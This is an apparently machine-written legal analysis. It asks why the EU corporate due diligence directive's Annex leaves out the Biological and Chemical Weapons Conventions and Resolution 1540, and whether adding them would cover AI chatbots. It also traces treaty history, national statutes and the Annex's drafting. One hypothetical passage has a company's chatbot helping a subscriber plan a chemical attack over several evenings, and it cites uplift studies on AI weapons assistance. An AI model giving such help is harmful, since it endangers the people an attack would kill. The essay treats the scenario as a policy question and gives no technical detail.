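# Why weapons nonproliferation law is missing from corporate due diligence annexes, and whether adding it would cover AI assistance with weapons

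## Due diligence annexes, weapons treaties and AI assistance

Corporate due diligence laws require large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their business, prevent or reduce it, and remedy the damage they cause. A leading example is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) on corporate sustainability due diligence (the due diligence directive), which EU legislators cut back in February 2026 with *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). Member states must turn a directive into national law, which companies must then follow.

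Under the due diligence directive, a harm counts only if it results from breaching a right, prohibition or treaty covered by the directive's Annex. The Annex covers human rights, labour standards and the environment, but includes no arms control treaties. It omits the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which together oblige states to keep biological and chemical weapons out of private hands. This gap hardly matters for a clothing retailer, but it matters more for a company whose AI model can answer a stranger's questions about making a weapon.

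### What a company has to do

Suppose a clothing company buys cloth from a mill that uses forced labour. Under the due diligence directive, the company must have a due diligence policy, with a code of conduct for itself, its subsidiaries and its business partners. It must use reasonably available information to identify the areas of its business where harm is most likely and most severe, then examine those areas in depth. If it finds the forced labour at the mill, it must take "appropriate measures", such as seeking contractual assurances and checking that the mill keeps them, changing its own purchasing practices, or giving a small supplier money and training. If these measures fail, it must take on no new business with the mill and, where the contract's governing law allows, suspend the existing relationship, unless suspension would foreseeably do manifestly more harm. It must also consult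 workers and others whose rights are at stake, run a complaints procedure, review at least every five years whether its measures work, and publish an annual statement unless EU reporting rules already cover it.

The duty to repair is narrower than the duty to prevent, because a company must remedy only harm it caused alone or jointly with others. If the mill alone caused the harm, the clothing company may provide a remedy but does not have to.

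Appropriate measures are those that can address the harm effectively, in proportion to its severity and likelihood, and that are reasonably available to the company. A company can therefore comply even if harm still occurs. But ignorance is a weak defence, because the duty to prevent covers harms the company should have identified as well as those it did.

The mill falls within the company's chain of activities, which consists of the suppliers who contribute to its goods or services and the distributors who transport, store or distribute its products on its behalf. The directive treats this chain separately from the company's own operations, meaning what the company itself does. Customers are part of neither, so what a buyer does with a product falls outside the chain of activities. It is much harder to determine whether the resulting harm can still arise from the company's own operations.

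National supervisory authorities enforce these duties. They can investigate companies, order them to stop infringements, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide net turnover, according to the European Commission. Compensation for victims is less certain. The original text required member states to create civil liability for breaches, but the 2026 amendment removed that requirement. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), noted that victims may still be able to sue under the general tort law of many member states. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argued that member states should provide for such claims even without an EU obligation.

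### The list that defines harm

The due diligence directive defines an adverse impact as harm to people or the environment that results from breaching something the Annex covers. Part I of the Annex has sixteen entries on human rights and labour, beginning with the right to life. It then lists the treaties behind them: the UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and eight core conventions of the International Labour Organization. Part II has another sixteen entries, drawn from environmental treaties on subjects such as endangered species, hazardous waste and pollution from ships.

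Some entries in the Annex concern subjects related to weapons. The Annex includes treaties on mercury, persistent organic pollutants and trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, but these cover dangerous substances as pollutants and traded goods. The entry on child labour covers the forced recruitment of children for armed conflict. Arms appear only in the definition of the chain of activities, which excludes the distribution of weapons and other export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export.

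The Annex's first entry, the right to life, complicates any proposal to add a weapons treaty, because a chemical attack kills people. The entry's example is a death that a security guard causes because the company failed to instruct or control them, but the wording leaves room for other cases. A weapons treaty would therefore have to add something that the right to life does not already cover.

### Where the directive stands

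No company has yet had to comply. The consolidated text and the European Commission's account of it give the following timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council adopt the directive, which enters into force on 25 July |
| 14 April 2025 | A first amendment, Directive (EU) 2025/794, postpones some of the dates |
| 24 February 2026 | Directive (EU) 2026/470 narrows the directive, with effect from 18 March |
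| 26 July 2027 | The Commission's main guidelines for companies fall due |
| 26 July 2028 | Deadline for member states to pass national laws |
| 26 July 2029 | Companies must comply |
| 1 January 2030 | Reporting duties begin, for financial years starting on or after this date |
| 26 July 2031 | The Commission's first review falls due, including whether to change the Annex |

The 2026 amendment reduced the number of companies in scope. The main rule now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. A non-EU company needs more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. According to Linklaters, the amendment also deleted a separate duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

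The directive's scope is still contested. In August, Abdulla (2026) reported in *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* that the United States was pressing the EU to limit which companies the directive covers. In November, American business groups told Senate leaders that the directive threatens the American economy and US sovereignty (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026). Several leading AI developers are American, so narrowing the directive's coverage of foreign companies could exclude them regardless of what the Annex lists.

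The directive was not written to regulate AI, and its articles contain no AI-specific rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, nonetheless lists the directive among AI policy frameworks in its online catalogue, under the entry *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it. A company that does what the treaty forbids breaks no law unless domestic law forbids private persons to do the same. States usually close that gap through national implementation, which means passing laws that apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires each state party to make it a crime for anyone to do what the convention forbids states to do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections,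 explains in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that national courts can then try individuals and corporations.

Legislators can also copy a treaty's content into a different kind of statute, as they did in the Annex. The Minamata Convention on Mercury requires states to end the manufacture, import and export of certain products that contain mercury. The Annex restates this as a prohibition, so a company in scope has to look for breaches in its own plants and among its suppliers. The company's duty comes from the national law that implements the directive, not from the convention itself.

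Copying a treaty's duties into an annex works well where a company could itself do, or refrain from doing, what the treaty describes. For example, a manufacturer can stop putting mercury in its products. But the central demand of Resolution 1540 is that states "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws", and it is much less clear what a manufacturer should do with that duty.

### The weapons instruments

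The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It in effect bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling and using biological and toxin weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), it has 189 states parties. Each must prohibit and prevent the making and keeping of such weapons on its territory.

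The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using chemical weapons, and assisting others in doing so. It has 193 states parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, and a system of declarations and inspections that extends to the civilian chemical industry.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to assist or finance such efforts. Although the resolution is not a treaty, it binds every UN member state because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains.

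The resolution defines a "non-state actor" as a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority when carrying out activities the resolution covers. This is wider than the everyday meaning, which suggests a terrorist group. It covers both a lone attacker and a company acting on its own account.

Under the general purpose criterion, an agent or chemical is a prohibited weapon because of its intended purpose, whether or not it is on a list. Chlorine shows why the rule exists, because it is widely used in industry and is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but the OPCW notes that attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years.

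In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes this definition. The newer abbreviation CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. AI risk documents often use it loosely. For example, the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which sets out systemic risks from AI, applies the term to accidents as well as attacks. Of the three instruments, only Resolution 1540 deals with nuclear weapons, and none bans radiological weapons as such, so adding all three to the Annex would still leave part of CBRN uncovered.

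### A stranger, a chatbot and a chemical attack

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers. A subscriber whom nobody at the company has met uses it over several evenings to plan an attack with a toxic chemical, and the model helps. The company doesn't know about the plan or want it to succeed.

Present AI systems can give the kind of help in the example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions and help with failed procedures, but that its effect on real-world risk is uncertain because there are practical barriers to making these weapons, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

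Researchers try to measure that effect as uplift, which is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to make a weapon compared with other available tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift. The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) made the usual comparison, between participants who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet and participants who had only the internet. All of them attempted a complex but common laboratory procedure. The researchers wanted a physical task because making a dangerous agent is much harder than describing one, especially for a novice.

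Uplift also depends on who receives the assistance. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting, and is still limited by expertise and physical execution. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into a working operation. States may gain relatively less because they start with more capability. Uplift studies also vary in design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that range from a classroom exercise to controlled laboratory trials, and an uplift figure from one design is a poor guide to the results of another.

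A subscriber who makes or uses a chemical weapon, or attempts to, commits a crime in any state that has carried out its duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540.

A company that unknowingly helped with a weapon may not be criminally liable, because criminal offences usually require a mental element, such as knowledge, intent or carelessness. Liability could also arise under export law, which controls dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses. A catch-all control extends this to unlisted items when the exporter knows or is told of a weapons end use, so the company's ignorance may protect it here too.

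Due diligence law looks useful here because its duties begin before any harm occurs and cover harm the company should have identified. But it is difficult to apply because the subscriber is a customer.

The two questions are why EU legislators left the weapons instruments out of the Annex, and whether including them would oblige the company in this example to prevent its model from helping with the attack. Including them would create that obligation only if the company were large enough to come under the directive, the model's answers counted as the company's own operations even though the attack is the subscriber's act, and the harm resulted from breaching a rule that a company, as opposed to a state, can breach.

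## How weapons law came to bind private persons, 1972 to 2004

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but it left states free to make them and did not cover the conduct of private citizens. Over the next eighty years, states extended the ban to development and production, and to people and companies as well as governments. The Biological Weapons Convention largely left it to each state to decide how to apply the ban to people and companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly required states to do so, and Resolution 1540 then imposed a similar duty on every UN member.

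### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I bans biological agents and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it does not list specific agents. It also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

This is the general purpose criterion in its earliest treaty form. A vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria, but the same strain is a prohibited weapon if a person keeps it for no peaceful reason. Quantity matters too, so a laboratory with far more anthrax than its vaccine work requires would have to explain the surplus. The criterion also covers agents that nobody had made or imagined in 1972. However, purpose is hard to prove, because an inspector can identify what is growing in a fermenter without being able to tell what it is for.

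Article III bans transfers more broadly than it bans assistance. A state may not transfer the prohibited items to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes private groups, but the ban on assistance covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. UNODA's summary of the convention describes this as a ban on assisting "anyone", which is broader than the treaty's wording. States parties have since declared at their review conferences that the article covers recipients at every level, including within a country. Still, a legislator who copied Article III word for word would enact a ban on assistance that does not mention a lone attacker.

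The Biological Weapons Convention applies to private persons indirectly, through Article IV, which requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A law that only punishes people afterwards may not satisfy the duty to prevent. But the article doesn't mention companies or individuals, or require states to create a criminal offence. Each state must take "any necessary measures" and decides for itself what those are. The United States joined the convention in 1975 and did not pass a dedicated criminal statute until 1990.

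No international body checks whether a state has done enough. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The parties also agreed to exchange information every year, including on their national laws, but many do not. As a result, there is no body of decisions on what Article IV requires of a private laboratory, let alone a software company.

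### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, is much more specific. Article I(1)(d) forbids a state party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. "Anyone" includes governments, criminal gangs and individuals, and "in any way" covers any form of help.

Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) count as weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Under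 this definition, many ordinary products would be chemical weapons if someone intended them for a purpose that isn't permitted.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must report and what inspectors may visit, not what counts as a chemical weapon. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and industry now makes in bulk for plastics. Under Article VI and its detailed rules, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year.

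A government can't make that declaration without information from the plant's owner. Under the OPCW's checklist for legislators, national law must therefore require "natural and legal persons", meaning people and bodies such as companies, to report the necessary data to a national authority. This duty applies even to a company that has done nothing wrong and suspects nobody. It is the nearest thing in the convention to due diligence, but it depends on which chemicals a company handles and in what amounts, not on how a stranger might misuse its products.

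Article VII requires each state to extend the convention's prohibitions to private persons, both natural and legal, through criminal law. Each state must also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but here the text mentions only natural persons, so a state can meet this requirement without prosecuting its companies for what they do in other countries.

In March 1995 members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and had no statute aimed specifically at making or possessing sarin. Its parliament passed one the following month. Such a law matters because police can use it when they find a laboratory before an attack, when a murder charge is of little use.

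States have implemented Article VII in different ways. India's law on the convention reproduces parts of the treaty in a schedule of provisions that "shall have the force of law", according to the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Those provisions still begin "Each State Party undertakes", so a prosecutor cannot charge a chemist with breaching them. Copying treaty text into a statute therefore works only if the statute also contains offences that apply to persons. Adding the convention to the due diligence directive's Annex would raise a similar drafting problem.

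### Why the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540

In 2004, when the UN had 191 members, Chatham House counted 151 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and 164 to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A group that wanted a weapon could look for a country outside the treaties, or for one that had joined but never passed laws to implement them.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists would do this. They also worried about the manufacturers, shippers and brokers who were increasingly supplying weapons-related goods and knowledge to states, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries' programmes.

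Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm that supplied the network, made centrifuge parts that investigators traced to Libya's nuclear programme. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the firm had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. A law against knowingly helping with a nuclear weapon would not have applied to a firm that believed this. An export control officer who asked where the parts were going, and why, might have stopped the shipment.

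The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. To act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it treated the spread of these weapons in general, rather than a particular crisis, as a threat to international peace. According to Chatham House, decisions under Chapter VII override a state's other international obligations. They do not by themselves authorise force, and the United Kingdom assured other states during the negotiations that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

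### What Resolution 1540 requires

In paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council decided that no state may itself give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This covers the assistance to private groups that Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly forbid.

Paragraph 2 requires states to pass "appropriate effective laws" on private conduct. Those laws must cover making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring and using the weapons, as well as attempting, assisting or financing these activities or taking part as an accomplice. The paragraph mentions terrorist purposes "in particular", so the duty is not limited to terrorism. It does not specify a mental element, so a state could limit its offence to people who intend to help an attacker or include people who are merely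 careless, and could describe either law as appropriate.

Paragraph 3 requires controls on materials before any crime takes place. States must account for sensitive items, guard them, police their borders and control exports, including by checking the final user. Chatham House points out that these controls are not limited to non-state actors, so they apply to a licensed factory as well as a smuggler.

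How far these duties go depends partly on the resolution's footnote, which defines a non-state actor as one without lawful authority for the particular activity. An ordinary business can therefore be a non-state actor for one shipment and not for the next. Chatham House gives the example of a company that transports chemical weapons without government permission.

Paragraph 3 controls "related materials", defined as materials, equipment and technology that relevant treaties and arrangements cover or that appear on national control lists. A weapon is therefore prohibited whatever it is made of, but the controls on the things used to make it depend largely on lists. Pakistan objected that states outside export control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not be made to accept those groups' lists. The definition of "means of delivery" also became narrower during drafting. Earlier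 drafts covered missiles and unmanned systems intended for these weapons, while the final text covers only those "specially designed" for them.

Paragraph 8(d) of Resolution 1540 "calls upon" states to develop ways to work with industry and the public and inform them about their obligations under these laws. In Council resolutions, "calls upon" is weaker than "decides", which introduces the binding paragraphs. Paragraph 8(d) also assumes that a company's obligations come from national law. The resolution itself gives companies no duties, although the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* contrasts it with instruments that mostly govern states.

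Some companies nonetheless take precautions that closely resemble due diligence. The logistics company DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, and also uses risk assessments and internal audits, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). Much of this screening checks names against sanctions lists. That works well for a parcel company with a named sender and recipient, but less well for an AI company whose dangerous customer isn't on any list.

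### The objection that the Council was legislating

Several states objected that fifteen Council members were using the resolution to make general law for 191 countries. India complained that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring compliance with them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Other speakers at an open Council meeting on 22 April 2004 preferred a treaty negotiated among all UN members.

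Supporters replied that treaty negotiations take years and the danger was immediate. They could also point out that the Council usually discusses drafts in private, but more than 30 states outside the Council commented on this one in public, and that Pakistan voted for the resolution after voicing its concerns. Chatham House was only partly persuaded, because the open meeting led to very few changes and the real bargaining had started between the United States and the United Kingdom. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, similarly described the text as narrowing to what the five permanent members could agree on.

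The objection has merit as a complaint about who makes international law, but states have still treated the resolution as binding. The Council has repeatedly renewed the mandate of the 1540 Committee, which monitors implementation, most recently until November 2032, and nearly every UN member has reported to it. The bargaining did affect the text, however. Words such as "appropriate" and "effective" made unanimous agreement easier, but the Stimson Center notes that many have since questioned them because countries differ on what is appropriate.

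### Who can be prosecuted, and for what state of mind

The table compares two American statutes and one German one, which show how much national implementation can vary.

| Law | Helping someone else | Mental element | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175 (United States, biological weapons) | Covers assistance to a foreign state or any organisation | Knowledge | Can be prosecuted |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 (United States, chemical weapons) | Covers assisting or inducing any person, "in any way" | Knowledge | Can be prosecuted |
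| War Weapons Control Act, section 20 (Germany, both kinds) | Covers inducing or promoting another person's offence | Intent, or gross carelessness with a lower penalty | Can be fined if a manager commits an offence |

The American provisions on assistance differ in the same way as the treaties. Section 175 covers knowing assistance to a state or an organisation, so a prosecutor would charge someone who had helped a lone individual under the general federal law on aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help the crime succeed. Section 229 covers assistance to any person, as Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

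The word "knowingly" makes it hard to bring a case against a company that did not know what its customer was doing. American courts relax the requirement a little by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that merely failed to monitor its service would not meet that test, but one that switched off its monitoring because staff had begun to report suspicious conversations might.

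German law goes further. Parliament added section 20 and related offences in 1990, after it emerged that the German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. A person who, through gross carelessness, promotes someone else's work on a biological or chemical weapon can go to prison for up to three years. Ordinary carelessness is enough to convict someone who makes or transfers the weapon themselves. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but its law on regulatory offences allows authorities to fine a company when a manager commits an offence. The same law penalises business owners who negligently fail to supervise their staff, if proper supervision would have prevented a breach or made it much harder.

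A state may punish carelessness, and at least one large EU member, Germany, does, so the common description of weapons law as a set of intentional crimes is too simple. But neither convention requires states to punish carelessness, and the German offence applies only to people who were grossly careless and whose conduct promoted the weapon. German supervision law is closer to due diligence, but it targets breaches inside the business rather than what customers do.

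### *Bond v. United States*

The best-known case under these statutes began when Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate online. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

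After postal inspectors filmed Bond at the mailbox, federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon under section 229. The weapons charge fit the statute's wording because both substances were toxic and Bond wanted to hurt someone, which is not a peaceful purpose. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

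In 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the conviction under section 229 could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly intended section 229 to cover purely local crimes, which American states normally prosecute. He reasoned that an ordinary speaker would not call Bond's conduct chemical warfare, and that the government's reading would turn common household products into potential chemical weapons. Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought that the statute did cover Bond's conduct, but that the Constitution did not give Congress the power to reach it.

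Scalia had the stronger textual argument. The definition in section 229 closely tracks Article II of the convention, which requires neither a minimum number of victims nor warfare. The general purpose criterion is deliberately broad so that a state or a terrorist cannot escape it by choosing an unusual chemical. That breadth causes little trouble in a treaty between governments, which are not concerned with personal disputes. Once a legislature applies the same words to private persons, someone has to decide whether putting poison on a neighbour's doorknob out of jealousy counts as using a chemical weapon.

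The majority's solution relied on the division of power between the US federal government and the states, so it would not transfer directly to Europe. A European authority that applied the convention to companies would have to set its own lower limit. Otherwise, a company might have to treat a customer's attempt to poison a spouse as a chemical weapons matter.

Bond chose the chemicals and the victim, so her state of mind was never in doubt, and the courts did not have to decide what the people who supplied the materials should have known. Prosecutors did not charge the online seller of the potassium dichromate. They had little reason to under section 229, because nothing suggested that the seller knew of the plan.

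### How far states have legislated

Nearly all states have reported under Resolution 1540. By August 2025, 185 states had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). States had submitted 539 reports in all, and 39 had submitted voluntary action plans. UNODA reports that 157 states had named an official as a point of contact by March 2026.

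These figures reflect reporting more than legislation, because a state that reports having no relevant statute still counts as having reported. The 1540 Committee records each state's measures in a table called a matrix, but its *1540 Matrices* carry a notice that they do not prejudge any discussion of whether a state complies. Points of contact also vary in quality. The Stimson Center describes a survey that reached 105 of the 123 states with contacts in 2020 and received 34 replies. Many of the officials had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

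The number of laws actually passed is less encouraging. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted export control legislation, and describes this as considerable progress over a decade. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must tell the OPCW what laws they have passed, and in the early 2020s a sizeable minority still lacked legislation covering all the main requirements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no body with the power to check its members' laws.

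The 1540 Committee has limited means to close these gaps. Its expert group has no agreed mandate to approach a government uninvited. In March 2026 the group had only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider writing a technical guide to implementation, and the Committee published its first, on export controls, about fifteen years later. States are now updating their matrices for a comprehensive review in 2027.

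The gaps affect a private person's legal risk. In a country with a full set of laws, police can arrest the subscriber from the chatbot example before any attack, when there is only a plan and some chemicals in a garage. Without those laws, prosecutors may have to rely on general offences such as attempted murder, which can be harder to prove at that stage.

### Punishment and precaution

Even if states fully implemented their obligations in national law, the chatbot's developer would usually commit no offence unless someone there knew of the plan or deliberately avoided finding out, however easily the company could have stopped the model from answering. Germany's offence of gross carelessness covers some of these cases, but not all.

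Weapons law contains precautionary duties, but they mainly cover materials, facilities and shipments that a regulator can identify in advance. A chemical company must report its output, a laboratory must lock up its pathogens, and an exporter must check the final user of a controlled item.

The due diligence directive instead starts with the company's own duties, which the company can breach without knowing about any particular wrongdoer. The directive could take its definition of the harm from the weapons instruments, but they contain almost nothing about the care a company must take to avoid contributing to that harm unknowingly.

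## How the EU list of treaties was drawn up, 2017 to 2024

The duty to look for harm before it happens came into company law from human rights policy, not arms control. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which companies should identify, prevent and account for the harm they do to people's rights. Several European countries later made parts of the standard compulsory. France passed a law in 2017 that set a general duty and listed no treaties. Germany's 2021 law included a list of treaties, most of which went into the EU's first draft.

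### France without a list, Germany with one

France's duty of vigilance law followed the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building of clothing factories in Bangladesh, in which more than 1,100 people died. It applies to companies that, together with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each company must publish and carry out a plan for mapping its risks, checking its subsidiaries and regular suppliers, taking measures against serious harm, giving people a way to report problems, and tracking whether the measures work. The plan must cover serious violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms, and serious harm to people's health and safety and to the environment.

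No treaty defines these terms, so a French company could not leave chemical weapons out of its plan merely because a list omits them. But a duty this broad is hard to enforce. The French parliament voted for fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect. It held that terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" and "human rights" were too imprecise to justify punishment. A court can still order a company to comply, and victims can sue for damages.

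Germany's supply chain act, by contrast, excludes civil liability, as León Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Melanie Schneider note in *Including the Arms Sector in the EU Corporate Due Diligence Directive* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). As passed in 2021, it relied on a federal office that could fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover. Its annex lists fourteen instruments: the two UN human rights covenants, eight core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a protocol to one of them, and treaties on mercury, persistent organic pollutants and hazardous waste.

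The human rights and labour treaties follow the UN Guiding Principles, which set a minimum that every company should respect: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two covenants and the ILO's principles on fundamental rights at work. The choice of environmental treaties resulted from a dispute within Germany's governing coalition. Ministers agreed in February 2021 to cover environmental damage mainly where it harms people, and to add the treaties on mercury and organic pollutants, both of which aim to protect human health. The Bundestag added the hazardous waste treaty shortly before the final vote.

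All three environmental treaties also contain specific bans that an official can check against a factory or a shipment. Such bans suit a law that imposes fines, which may have influenced the choice of treaties. The French fines show why specific bans would matter.

*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that French and German legislators aimed their laws at large multinationals in general, not technology companies, so the laws may need some adaptation for that sector. The two laws gave the EU a reason to act. In the European Parliament's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2023), the legal affairs committee argued that differing national laws called for common rules, so that companies could compete on equal terms.

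### The Commission's draft of 2022

The European Commission proposed the due diligence directive on 23 February 2022. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, then each adopted a position. (In this section, "the Council" means this body, not the UN Security Council.) For the negotiations, Council staff prepared a table of several hundred pages, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which sets the three institutions' versions side by side.

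The Commission's list of human rights instruments had fifteen entries. Besides the covenants and the ILO conventions, it included treaties on genocide, torture, children's rights, disability rights, racial discrimination and discrimination against women, and several declarations, which are not treaties.

The Commission's draft also listed the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, together with its protocol on human trafficking. The matching prohibition covered only human trafficking, so listing the convention did not create an opening for other security treaties. The Commission left out the convention's protocol on the illegal manufacture and trade of firearms.

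The environmental part had twelve entries. Eight covered the same mercury, pollutant and waste prohibitions as the German act, in nearly the same words. The other four concerned biological diversity, endangered species, trade in hazardous chemicals, and substances that deplete the ozone layer.

The draft's entry on biological diversity came closest to covering biological weapons. It refers to the Cartagena Protocol, which governs the handling, transport and release of living modified organisms, including engineered viruses. But the entry protects biological diversity rather than people, and an attacker could use an ordinary strain of anthrax, which is not a modified organism.

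### What Parliament added and the Council removed

The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, cut twelve of the fifteen entries on the list of human rights instruments, leaving only the two covenants and the ILO core conventions. Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, kept the Commission's list and added eight instruments. These included the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, which protect people in armed conflict, and a UN and an OECD anti-corruption treaty.

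The table tracks the main groups up to the February 2024 compromise, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

| Instruments | Commission, 2022 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Compromise, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN covenants and ILO core conventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
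| Treaties on genocide, torture, discrimination and disability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Convention against Transnational Organized Crime | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two anti-corruption treaties | No | No | Yes | No |
| Geneva Conventions and protocols | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Chemical Weapons Convention, Resolution 1540 | No | No | No | No |

A subject could stay on the list after its treaty was removed. The Council deleted the organised crime convention and the separate entry on human trafficking, but it added trafficking to the entry on slavery and tied that entry to the covenant on civil and political rights. So a company must still look for trafficking among its suppliers.

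The list of treaties matters mainly because of a residual clause. This clause covers rights that the Annex does not name but that one of its listed human rights treaties protects. It applies only if a company could abuse the right and could have foreseen the risk. Each time the Council deleted a treaty from the list, it therefore also removed some unnamed rights from the clause's coverage.

The negotiators met five times between June and December 2023. They restored the Convention on the Rights of the Child and agreed that two more ILO conventions, on safety at work, could be added once every member state had ratified them. They also slightly reworded the entry on the right to life. The Council's version used "including" to introduce deaths caused by poorly supervised security guards. The compromise uses "includes, but is not restricted to", which makes it clearer that the entry also covers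 other kinds of killing.

Several of Parliament's additions ended up in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. In the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024), recital 36 mentions the UN anti-corruption convention, and under recital 42, companies should adapt their due diligence in conflict areas in line with the Geneva Conventions. Parliament had also wanted the Annex to cover environmental damage that harms health by "causing epidemics". Recital 35 mentions epidemics, but only those that result from environmental degradation, so a deliberate release of a pathogen does not fit easily.

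Even if Parliament had got everything it asked for, the list would have done little about a chatbot user who plans a chemical attack as a private person in peacetime, because the Geneva Conventions apply to armed conflict.

None of the four versions contains a weapons treaty or Resolution 1540. The table covers only the positions that the institutions adopted. It would not show if a member of Parliament had proposed the Chemical Weapons Convention and lost in committee, or if a government had raised it in a working group and then dropped it.

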